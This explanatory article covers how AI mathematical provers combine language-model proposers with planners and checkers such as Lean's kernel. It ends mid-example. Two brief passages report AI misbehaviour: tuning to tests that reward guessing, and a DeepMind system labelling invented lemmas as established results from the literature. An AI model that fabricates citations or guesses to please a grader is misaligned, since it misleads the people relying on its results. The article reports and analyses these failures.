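# Planners and verifiers for language-model reasoning: what makes AI proofs reliable

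## Language models, formal proofs and search: the background

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write mathematical proofs. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used Claude to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which strengthens a conjecture open since 1859. Models also write wrong proofs that sound just as confident as correct ones, so most systems built for serious mathematics combine the model with other software. The model, called the *proposer*, suggests steps, lemmas or whole proofs, and a *checker*, or verifier, accepts or rejects them. Some systems add a *planner*, which chooses what to try next.

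The checker matters more as proofs get longer, because nobody is going to read millions of lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of machine-checkable code in 11 days (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). By comparison, Hales's own project, a checked proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing, ran to 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years.

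### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through an example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Generating a two-page proof takes a thousand or more of these random picks.

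So two runs on the same question usually differ. With the textbook's numbers, the chance that two runs agree on even this one word is 0.44² + 0.33² + 0.15² + 0.08², about one in three, and after a disagreement each run continues from a different beginning. Engineers control the amount of randomness through a setting, the temperature T, by which the software divides every score before computing probabilities:

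$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$. The probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at T = 0.5 and to 0.95 at T = 0.1, while at T = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. At T = 0 the software always takes the top token, which should make every run identical, but runs on commercial services often differ because requests share hardware with other users' requests and move between machines. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed the log probabilities that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned for the one-letter prompt "x" over two weeks and found that they fluctuated throughout. Such fluctuations can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

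But randomness gives the model more than one chance. If a single proposal is wrong with probability *e*, the *error rate*, then K independent attempts are all wrong with probability $e^K$. A model that fails on a problem 95% of the time has about a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in fifty such attempts. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how this depends on temperature for four fairly small models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each setting. The models always got some questions right at T = 0, and did so less often as the temperature rose. They solved other questions only with some randomness, and repeating those questions at T = 0 would not have helped because the models always got them wrong there. Higher temperatures also produce more nonsense. Because the right answer still has to be found among the fifty,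 sampling works best, as Orly and colleagues point out, where a program can check correctness automatically.

The sampling procedure does not test whether the text is true. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts the model to raise the probability of whatever token came next in the training text, so a false lemma worded like a true one can receive a high probability. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They then proved that such errors arise even when the training data contain none. Any model that assigns probabilities to texts can also be used to classify them as valid or invalid, and the rate at which it generates errors is, roughly, at least twice the rate at which it misclassifies texts. For facts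 with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, this means that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this first stage.

The 20% figure for birthdays doesn't carry over to mathematics, because a lemma, unlike a birthday, follows from other things a model may have learned. The paper's account of later training carries over better. Most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for a blank, so a developer who tunes a model to such tests rewards guessing.

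### One theorem in Lean

An ordinary proof persuades experts, who fill in the small steps themselves. A *formal proof*, as Hales defines it, is checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Checking a proof this way takes far too many steps to do by hand, so people write statements and proofs as code in software called a *proof assistant*. Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk's *History of Interactive Theorem Proving* describes a spectrum from software that only checks a proof a human has written out in detail to software that finds much of the proof under human guidance.

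Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Its community library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, and a new proof can use any of them.

The complete Lean theorem below states that if p and q both hold, then q holds and "p or s" holds for any proposition s.

```lean
theorem small (p q s : Prop) (hp : p) (hq : q) : q ∧ (p ∨ s) := by
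  apply And.intro
  · exact hq
  · apply Or.inl
    exact hp
```

The first line is the statement. `Prop` marks p, q and s as propositions, `hp` and `hq` are names for the assumptions that p and q hold, and the claim comes after the last colon, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". Everything after `by` is the proof, a list of commands called *tactics*. Each tactic either transforms the current goal into simpler goals or proves it. While someone is writing the proof, Lean displays the *proof state*, which consists of the available assumptions and the remaining goals.

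| Tactic | What it does | Goals that remain |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | q ∧ (p ∨ s) |
| `apply And.intro` | splits an "and" into its two halves | q, and p ∨ s |
| `exact hq` | closes the goal q with the assumption hq | p ∨ s |
| `apply Or.inl` | chooses to prove the left side of the "or" | p |
| `exact hp` | closes the goal p with the assumption hp | none |

Lean's official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, works through a closely related theorem in the same way. Research proofs look much the same, but their goals fill a screen and each tactic does far more.

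After the last column reaches "none", Lean still has to check the proof. As the tactics run, they assemble a *proof term*, a single expression in a much plainer core language. Without the preamble that introduces the assumptions, the term here is `And.intro hq (Or.inl hp)`. The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that makes the final decision on every step, computes what this term proves. `hp` is a proof of p, `Or.inl` turns a proof of p into a proof of p ∨ s, and `And.intro` joins that to `hq`, the proof of q. The result, q ∧ (p ∨ s), matches the statement, so the kernel accepts the term. If a faulty tactic had produced `And.intro hp (Or.inl hp)` instead, the kernel would reject it, because that term proves p ∧ (p ∨ s), which follows from the assumptions but is not the statement to be proved.

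### Why designers keep the kernel small

The kernel checks the proof term without any information about how it was found. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to writing a Lean kernel, concludes that tactics "do not need to be trusted at all". A tactic may run to thousands of lines, contain bugs, or call a language model over the internet without increasing the amount of code a sceptic has to trust. Other people can also rewrite a small kernel from scratch and compare it with the original. *Lean4Lean* (2026) presents one such checker, which can recheck all of Mathlib but takes 20% to 50% longer than the original kernel.

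The idea of checking proofs by computer is half a century older than AI proofs. In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began work on Automath, a language for writing whole mathematical theories so that a program could check them. Under the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after him, a system should store the full low-level proof so that anyone who doubts it can recheck it with a small independent program.

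Robin Milner arrived at a different design, partly because his first proof checker ran out of memory. That checker, LCF (for "logic of computable functions"), was built at Stanford in 1972. It stored every proof on a machine with about one megabyte of memory, and its users could not add their own commands. In the successor he built at Edinburgh, Milner kept the theorems and discarded the proofs. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) explains how that could be safe. A tactic, in Milner's sense, takes a goal G and returns a list of subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ together with a procedure that converts theorems solving the subgoals into a theorem solving G. Users could write tactics with faulty procedures, but the programming language had a special type for theorems, and only the basic rules of inference could create a value of that type. A faulty tactic might therefore fail or prove an irrelevant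 theorem, but it could not produce a theorem that didn't follow from those rules.

Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that these are rival designs. LCF saves memory but produces no certificate that an outsider can recheck, so a sceptic has to trust its kernel. Lean meets de Bruijn's criterion because it can export its proof terms. Both designs let an unreliable party write the proof, which matters more here than their differences. Milner had human users in mind, but the protection is the same when the user is a language model.

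### Searching for a proof

The table above makes the little theorem look like a straight road. It has a wrong turning. At the goal p ∨ s a prover could equally well choose `apply Or.inr`, which selects the right-hand side and leaves the goal s. Lean runs that tactic without an error, since a proof of s would indeed prove p ∨ s. But there is no assumption about s, and the only remedy is to go back and choose again. (An illegal move such as `exact hq` at the same point fails at once.)

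Researchers lay out the possibilities as a *search tree*, with goals as nodes and tactics as branches:

```text
q ∧ (p ∨ s)
└─ apply And.intro          both goals below need a proof
   ├─ q
   │  └─ exact hq           done
   └─ p ∨ s                 one successful branch is enough
      ├─ apply Or.inl → p
      │  └─ exact hp        done
      └─ apply Or.inr → s   stuck
```

The *search planner* is the part of a system that decides which partial proof to extend next and when to back up. *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system from the company Harmonic that uses a tree of this sort, with Lean's proof states at the nodes. In the diagram, "one" marks what *LeanTree* (2025) calls an OR node, where the prover picks one tactic, and "both" marks the resulting AND node, where it has to prove every goal. Keeping the goals separate also lets several processors work on them at once.

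Real search trees are far too big to explore in full. With 32 candidate tactics at each goal, there are more than 10¹⁵ sequences of ten tactics. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) describes a planner that generates 32 tactics with a language model at each state it expands and stops after 100 expansions, so it tries at most 3,200 tactics per attempt. It runs the tactics in Lean, in descending order of the average log probability per token the model gave them, and discards those that fail. It also uses the model's probabilities when choosing which state to expand next. More elaborate planners, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, learn to estimate which states are promising.

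The final proof can be correct even if the planner that found it has bugs. *Reap* (2026), a planner inspired by AlphaProof, adds a tactic to its search tree only if the tactic has run successfully in Lean. When the tree contains a finished proof, the program replays the chosen tactics from the beginning and runs Lean's ordinary checks on the result. A bug in the planner can waste computing time or cause it to miss a proof. Some systems replace the tree with an *agent loop*, in which the model writes a proof, receives the checker's error messages and revises the proof.

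### How a checker can err

A checker makes a *false accept* when it passes a wrong proposal and a *false reject* when it rejects a right one. Here *a* is the chance that it passes a wrong proposal, and *r* is the chance that it rejects a right one. A checker is *sound*, relative to stated rules and axioms, if it never passes a wrong proposal, meaning *a* is zero. A sound checker can still have any value of *r*, so even a program that rejects everything is sound.

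Lean's kernel is sound, provided that its logic is consistent and its code has no bugs. It can in principle reject valid proofs. Van Doorn and Buzzard (2019) discussed such proofs on the Lean community's forum. Van Doorn had never met one in practice, and adding a little detail to the proof gets around the problem. A much more common problem is a proof with a good idea but faulty code, which Lean correctly rejects.

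Language models that judge proofs or answers, known as *learned checkers*, accept some that are wrong and reject some that are correct, at rates that vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects measurements of these errors on answers to mathematics problems. One model produced 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. Another, on a different test set, had a false-positive rate of 2.0% but rejected 39.2% of correct responses.

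A false accept is more harmful than a false reject, after which the system can usually try again. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) notes that in its own system for olympiad problems, a false accept ends the search on an invalid proof, and no later stage looks for a better one. That system uses a panel of learned checkers. Relaxing the acceptance rule to 14 favourable judgments out of 16 raised the false-accept rate from about 1% to 17% and let in one incorrect proof for every correct proof it recovered. The change was clearly not worthwhile, though the 300 proofs in that audit leaned towards difficult cases, so the rates are not a reliable guide to the average proof.

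Lean's kernel, even if sound, checks only whether a theorem's proof is valid. Lean's reference manual treats what the theorem's statement means as a separate question. If someone had typed ∨ for the first ∧ in the example, Lean would also have accepted a proof of the weaker theorem. The risk of proving the wrong statement grows with *autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language by AI. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Solvers to Research* that a translation can compile, and even have a proof, but still change the meaning of its source. A formal statement is *faithful* if it means the same thing as the informal theorem. The kernel can't check this because it has no access to the informal theorem.

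People who build and study these systems disagree about what makes them reliable. Some hold that reliability must come from a checker outside the model, because no amount of training can guarantee that a model's proofs are correct. A related view gives much of the credit to the search planner, which builds a finished proof from unreliable suggestions. Others think models can now check their own proofs well enough that much of the work doesn't need a proof assistant. Still others object that a machine-checked proof settles less than it seems to, since the formal statement may not match the intended one, or the proof may be too hard for anyone to understand. Evidence can help answer the questions that divide them: whether errors multiply over a long chain of reasoning, whether an explicit planner still helps now that models revise their own work, how often learned and human checkers accept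 a wrong proof, and how far the proof assistant itself can be trusted.

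## The view that reliability must come from a checker outside the model

The best-known version of this view comes from Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), he describes what a language model does as "universal approximate retrieval". Because the model recombines what it has read, it is a good source of ideas, but no particular idea is guaranteed to be right. He would use the model to generate guesses and leave every decision about correctness to separate software.

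His group based its argument on planning problems rather than proofs because a short program can check any plan exactly. In Blocksworld, the standard example, a hand moves blocks one at a time until they match a goal arrangement. Each action has preconditions (the hand must be empty before it picks up a block) and effects. A program called VAL steps through a plan, checking every precondition and whether the final state meets the goal. Its role is much like that of Lean's kernel in checking proofs.

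Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) report in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans across their test domains ran without errors and reached the goal. GPT-4 solved 34% of 600 small Blocksworld problems when the prompt included one worked example. It solved 4% when the researchers replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading ones, a version they call Mystery Blocksworld. Renaming doesn't change the logic of the problems and makes no difference to an ordinary planning program, so they concluded that GPT-4 had mostly been retrieving plans that looked right.

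### Finding and checking

For many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. In graph colouring, for example, the task is to colour a set of points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. With four colours there are about a trillion ways to colour 20 points, but checking one of them against 60 lines takes 60 comparisons. The difference is more extreme for proofs, because Lean can check a finished proof mechanically, while no algorithm can decide for every statement whether a proof exists.

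Many researchers took this asymmetry as a reason to let models check themselves, since a model that can't reliably solve a problem might still recognise a wrong solution. Kambhampati thinks this misapplies the theory, which compares the work done by algorithms that carry out the search or the check. A short program that checks each line in the graph gets the full benefit of the check being easy. A model judges a colouring by generating likely text, just as it did to produce the colouring, so it won't necessarily get any of that benefit.

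Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this on 100 problems in each of four domains. In one set-up GPT-4 proposed an answer, judged it in a separate query, and tried again if it found fault, for up to 15 rounds. In another, a sound program did the judging and reported the first error it found. The third kept the sound program but gave no feedback at all, simply repeating the original prompt up to 25 times. (The Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24.)

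| Domain | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, first error reported | Sound checker, no feedback | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 42% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 44% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 72% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 14% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

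Self-checking made results worse in three of four domains. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so it usually replaced a correct answer with a worse one. In the Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Stechly and colleagues inferred from the no-feedback column that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the criticism matters little. That fits three of the domains, but it fits Blocksworld less well, because the loop there reached 60% when the checker reported only "wrong" and 87% when it identified the first faulty action.

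### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues based a design on these results and named it LLM-Modulo, after a family of logic solvers that pass specialised questions to specialised modules.

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. Translators, which can be language models too, put the plan into the format that each critic needs.
3. A bank of critics examines it. *Hard* critics test correctness: VAL checks that every action is legal, and others might check a budget or a timetable. *Soft* critics judge matters such as style or the user's preferences.
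4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the system returns it. Otherwise a controller merges the complaints into a new prompt, which may contain anything from a bare "try again" to a full list of errors, and the model proposes again.

The guarantee of correctness comes entirely from the hard critics, so the soft critics can be language models. The model determines whether the system finds a plan at all.

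In this approach, experts help write down the rules of a domain once, and a user may clarify an incomplete request, but nobody keeps prompting the model towards a better answer. That would take too much time. It would also make the results poor evidence of the model's ability, because a user who knows the answer and keeps prompting until it appears has done the checking. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner.

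Some planning problems can be solved without a language model. Fast Downward, an existing planning program, solves every problem in the standard Blocksworld test set in about a tenth of a second. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that where such a solver applies, it can be orders of magnitude more efficient. They intend the loop for problems that no solver's input language covers, such as planning a holiday with a budget, a route and a preference for varied sights. For these, writing a critic for each requirement is easier than writing a solver for all of them together. *SymStep* (2026) applies the same principle to chains of logical reasoning, using a deterministic program to check each claim as the model makes it.

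In the group's early trials, with VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds and 70% of those in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages by truck and plane. On a travel-planning test, the best prompting methods got GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.7%. The loop raised that score about sixfold within ten rounds, but it was still low.

OpenAI's o1 models, released in September 2024, generate long hidden reasoning before they answer and were much better proposers than GPT-4. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) ran o1-preview on their five hardest test sets, first alone and then in the loop, stopping after ten rounds or once the gains levelled off.

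| Test set | Problems | o1-preview alone | Cost | In the loop | Rounds | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 110 | 24% | $52 | 98% | 7 | $139 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 55 | 13% | $43 | 44% | 7 | $203 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 50 | 64% | $27 | 94% | 10 | $56 |
| Travel planning | 180 | 10% | $68 | 65% | 10 | $432 |
| Trip planning, ten cities | 200 | 4% | $131 | 16% | 4 | $535 |

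The trip-planning run ended after four rounds because costs were rising. But a loop can also save money by making a cheaper model good enough. On a calendar-scheduling test, the smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, scored 94% for $2.70 on its own. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model without the extra reasoning, scored 97% for $2.48 in a loop of up to 50 rounds. These differences are small and come from a single domain. The more interesting difference is that the loop returned nothing when it failed, whereas o1-mini returned a wrong meeting.

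### The arithmetic of guessing and checking

Neither a better proposer nor more guesses can remove the need for a good checker, and a little algebra shows why. Let *p* = 1 − *e* be the chance that one proposal is right. The chance of at least one right answer in *k* independent tries is then

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If one proposal in ten is right, 22 tries give a 90% chance of getting at least one right. If only one in 1,000 is right, the same chance takes 2,302 tries, which is routine for a computer, though a person would find it tedious.

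The formula holds for a single problem with its own *p*, but not when *p* is an average over many problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves problems from a set called MATH 27% of the time on average. With that average as *p*, the formula predicts that the model will solve 96% of the problems within ten tries. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated 61% from the measured success rates of the individual problems. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and repeated tries don't help with those.

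The formula also counts only whether a right answer exists somewhere among the attempts. Something still has to pick it out. Of all proposals, a fraction *e* are wrong, and the checker passes a fraction *a* of those, which makes *ea*. A fraction 1 − *e* are right, and the checker passes 1 − *r* of those, which makes (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*). The *undetected error rate* *u*, the chance that an accepted proposal is wrong, is therefore

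$$u=\frac{ea}{ea+(1-e)(1-r)}$$

Suppose a checker catches 95% of wrong proofs and passes 90% of right ones, so *a* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1. That sounds respectable. Here is what it does with 100,000 proposals, next to a sound checker with the same *r*:

| Proposals that are right | *a* | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs accepted | Share of accepted proofs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.05 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 33% |
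| 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | 4,995 | 90 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0% |

The first two rows differ only in the difficulty of the problem, but the same checker goes from doubtful in the first to worthless in the second. An imperfect checker fails worst on the hardest problems, where people most want help and are least able to spot mistakes themselves.

Trying again makes no difference to *u*. A system that stops at the first accepted proposal is right, within *k* tries, with probability

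$$(1-u)\,\bigl(1-(1-s)^k\bigr),\qquad s=ea+(1-e)(1-r)$$

where *s* is the chance that any given proposal passes. This is Iyengar's result in the notation used here. As *k* grows the second factor approaches one and success gets stuck at 1 − *u*. In the middle row of the table, *s* is about 5%, so the system halts after some 20 tries, usually hundreds or thousands of tries before a right proof would have turned up, and 98 times out of 100 it halts on a wrong one.

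Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling in programming tasks, where the checker was a set of tests that missed some bugs. They ran a much more thorough set of tests on solutions that had passed the first. Weaker models had a higher proportion of accepted solutions that were wrong, and some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. When the researchers also applied a penalty for each wrong solution that got through, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, even ignoring computing time, and it was zero for a weak model with a heavy penalty. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic marking of mathematics answers with marking by hand. Automatic marking wrongly passed a higher proportion of solutions on harder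 test sets, and drawing more samples did not close the gap between the two methods.

Asking several language-model judges helps less than it would if they erred independently, because they find the same mistakes plausible. On one set of mathematics problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. If the judges' errors were independent, most of them would rarely accept the same wrong answer.

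With a sound checker *a* is zero, so *u* is zero whatever the values of *e* and *r* (as long as the checker accepts something). False rejects only increase the number of tries needed, unless the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, which Stroebl and colleagues doubt happens much in practice. If one proposal in 1,000 is right and *r* = 0.1, a 90% chance of success takes 2,558 tries, compared with 2,302 without false rejects. The system may solve no more problems with a sound checker than without one, but when it fails it gives no answer instead of a wrong one.

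### What the makers of formal provers add

Mathematics already has sound checkers, so people who build provers around Lean tend to hold this view too. The position paper *Formal Mathematical Reasoning* (2024) called the approach "indispensable" for the next stage of AI mathematics. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only when its system, *Aristotle*, has produced a complete Lean proof, and by that standard it solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic acknowledges that the system's informal proofs typically have gaps and that the lemmas it writes in Lean contain errors, so the system feeds Lean's error messages back to the model for correction, much as LLM-Modulo does with VAL.

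The best illustration is a set of failures reported in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues ran a Google DeepMind system on 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, and it proved nine. They then read the most promising unfinished attempts on a sample of the others. In several, the argument relied on lemmas that the system had labelled as established results from the literature, although no such results existed.

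In an ordinary written proof, an invented lemma looks like a citation, and a referee who trusts it will accept the proof. In Lean, each of these lemmas was marked `sorry`, a placeholder that lets a file compile while a proof is missing. The system treats any file containing `sorry` as unfinished, so the invented lemmas left problems unsolved rather than producing false theorems.

The `sorry`s left in an unfinished proof also show where the difficulty lies. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports giving Aristotle a research paper to translate into Lean. After 40 hours, it had produced 751 lines with two `sorry`s, both at the deepest parts of the paper. Given the same inputs, the LeanMarathon system produced 8,513 lines with none. Both systems used the same checker, so the difference came from how well they proposed proofs.

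### Only as good as its proposer

That comparison also supports the usual objection to the scheme, that a checker can't accept a proof nobody has proposed. Valmeekam and colleagues acknowledge that a program emitting random strings would eventually produce the right answer, but too rarely to be useful, and that a model with a blind spot might never produce it. An external checker does little for a weak proposer except catch its failures. In Valmeekam and colleagues' experiments, the loop raised o1-mini's score on Sokoban from 10.9% to 12.7%, which is one more puzzle out of 55, and the early loop reached only about 10% on Mystery Blocksworld.

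The reply is that the proposer can be replaced without losing the guarantee. The Arizona group swapped o1-preview in for older models and kept the same kind of loop. Proposers have since improved far beyond what the group expected. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new planning tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). In the current version of their results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 of the tasks, against 234 for the best of three leading planning programs. It still solves 231 when every name is replaced by a random string. The claim that LLMs can't plan is no longer true, but Corrêa and colleagues still ran every plan through VAL and threw out those that failed, since a model that usually plans well can't guarantee that a given plan is valid.

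*Verbalized Algorithms* (2025) raises a different objection, that it may be impossible to build a sound checker for informal questions, such as those about emotions or ethics. This objection is weak in mathematics, where Lean can express most of what people want to prove.

A newer result also weakens the claim that models can't check themselves. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro criticise its own Blocksworld plans. They told it to go through the actions one by one, test the preconditions and write out the resulting state. Its score rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without an external checker. The model dates from 2024, like most of the negative results, so the earlier failures were probably due at least partly to how researchers had prompted the models.

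The case for an outside checker is therefore stronger when it rests on the arithmetic than on what models were bad at in 2024. In Blocksworld with five blocks, a good share of proposals are right, and a decent learned checker does well. If only one proposal in 1,000 is right, a checker can pass no more than about one wrong proof in 110,000 if wrong proofs are to make up at most 1% of those accepted.

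## The view that a search planner turns suggestions into proofs

A sound checker rejects wrong proofs, but it helps much less partway through a proof. This is because a legal tactic can still lead to a dead end, as `apply Or.inr` did in the small Lean theorem.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving*, describe such a case in Rocq, another proof assistant. The theorem is about data items laid out one after another in memory from some starting position. It states that two lists joined together are correctly aligned exactly when the first list is aligned at that position and the second is aligned where the first one ends. A model fixed the starting position and then began an induction on the first list, and Rocq accepted both tactics. This kind of induction removes the first item and applies an assumption to the rest of the list. But the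 assumption now covered only a list starting at the fixed position, and the rest of the list starts further along, so the assumption could not be applied. Beginning the induction before fixing the position would have avoided the problem.

The system therefore needs a way to choose which legal steps to pursue. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and one in ten suggested tactics is useful at each step. Whole proofs written blindly would succeed about once in ten billion attempts. A system that immediately recognised every useful step would need about 100 suggestions, ten for each step. No real planner comes close to that, but the gap is so large that even a poor guide could save a great deal of work.

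### Best-first search in GPT-f

*Proving Theorems Recursively* (2024) points out that most provers that search with a language model use an approach that began with GPT-f. Polu and Sutskever built GPT-f at OpenAI and described it in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020). It works in Metamath, a formal system whose only rule is to substitute expressions for the variables in theorems already proved. For example, a proof of 3 + 2 = 5 can use the theorem that two things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, but it must specify that third thing. The proof in Metamath's library uses 4 + 1, which leaves the goals 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. Because 4 + 1 doesn't appear in the original goal, it would be hard to find mechanically. Polu and Sutskever hoped that a language model could supply such terms.

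The search itself is simple:

1. The planner puts the theorem in a queue of open goals.
2. It takes the goal with the highest priority and asks the model for 32 tactics.
3. Metamath's checker runs them, and the subgoals from every legal tactic join the queue.
4. The planner repeats this until it has a complete proof or has expanded 128 goals.

In the first version, a goal's priority was the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to the tactics leading to it. For example, a goal reached by tactics with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2 had priority log 0.1. This is called *best-first search*. The product of the probabilities shrinks with every step, so seven tactics in a row with probability 0.5 rank below a single tactic with probability 0.01. As a result, the planner tends to spread out near the top of the tree when it should follow a promising line deeper.

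Polu and Sutskever then replaced this priority with a learned *value function*, an estimate of the chance that a goal can be proved. They ran searches on theorems from the training set, labelled each goal as proved or not, and trained the model to predict the label. If a tactic produced several goals, the planner multiplied their estimates, because the tactic is useful only if all of them can be proved. They also added the new proofs to the training data and repeated the process.

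After two rounds, a model with about 700 million parameters proved 47.2% of the validation theorems, up from 42.6%. With the new proofs but no value function it reached only 43.2%, so most of the gain came from using the value function to guide the search. A model a quarter of that size gained more from the new proofs, which raised its score from 34.8% to 38.3%, than from the value function, which added another 2.4 points. With a larger budget, the final system proved 56.2% of a held-out test set, compared with the previous best of 21.2%. The Metamath community also accepted 23 of its proofs into the library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

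### HyperTree Proof Search

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, had a better way of choosing what to search next. Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022) adapted it at Meta in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*. They had to change it because a tactic that creates two subgoals achieves nothing until both are proved, whereas a chess program can concentrate on its opponent's most likely replies. A bad tactic also often leaves a goal that cannot be proved, while a weak chess move seldom loses the game immediately.

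HyperTree Proof Search selects a partial proof at each step. Starting from the theorem, the planner picks the best-looking tactic, then does the same for every subgoal that tactic creates, and continues until it reaches goals it hasn't expanded yet. Proving all of these goals would complete the proof. The model suggests tactics for each of them, and the proof assistant runs the tactics. A goal gets the value 1 if some tactic closes it and 0 if every suggested tactic fails. Otherwise, the value function estimates its value.

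The planner then *backs up* these values towards the theorem. Where a tactic created several subgoals, it multiplies their values. Two subgoals worth 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.09, so an easy half does not make up for a hopeless one. (Multiplying assumes that the chances are independent, which Lample and colleagues adopted for simplicity.)

To choose a tactic *t* at a goal, the planner computes a score for each candidate and takes the highest:

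$$\text{score}(t)=Q(t)+c\,P(t)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(t)}$$

*Q*(*t*) is the average of the values backed up through *t* so far, or 0.5 if the planner has never tried it. *P*(*t*) is the model's probability for the tactic, *N*(*t*) is the number of times the planner has chosen it, and *N* is the total for all tactics at that goal. The constant *c* sets how much the planner explores. The second term is largest for tactics that have a high probability and that the planner has rarely chosen. It shrinks as *N*(*t*) grows, so the choice gradually depends less on the model's probabilities and more on the backed-up values. Researchers call this rule PUCT, and they call methods that search with visit counts and averages this way *Monte Carlo tree search*.

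### A small search by hand

Suppose the model suggests tactics A, B and C for a theorem, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and each tactic leaves one goal. For the goal left by A, it suggests A1, A2 and A3, with the same three probabilities. For the goal left by B, it suggests B1, B2 and B3, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Let *c* = 1, and let ties go to the more probable tactic.

| Round | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Tactics followed | Value backed up | A afterwards | B afterwards |
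|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 0.7 | 1 visit, average 0.70 | no visits |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | A, A1 | 0 | 2 visits, average 0.35 | no visits |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.64 | B | 0.6 | 2 visits, average 0.35 | 1 visit, average 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.67 | B, B1 | 1 | 2 visits, average 0.35 | 2 visits, average 0.80 |

In round 1 the planner tries A, and the value function rates the resulting goal at 0.7. In round 2 the planner continues from there with A1 and reaches a new goal. The model suggests three tactics for it, but Lean rejects them all, so the planner deletes A1 as a dead end and backs up a value of 0. The average for A is now (0.7 + 0)/2 = 0.35.

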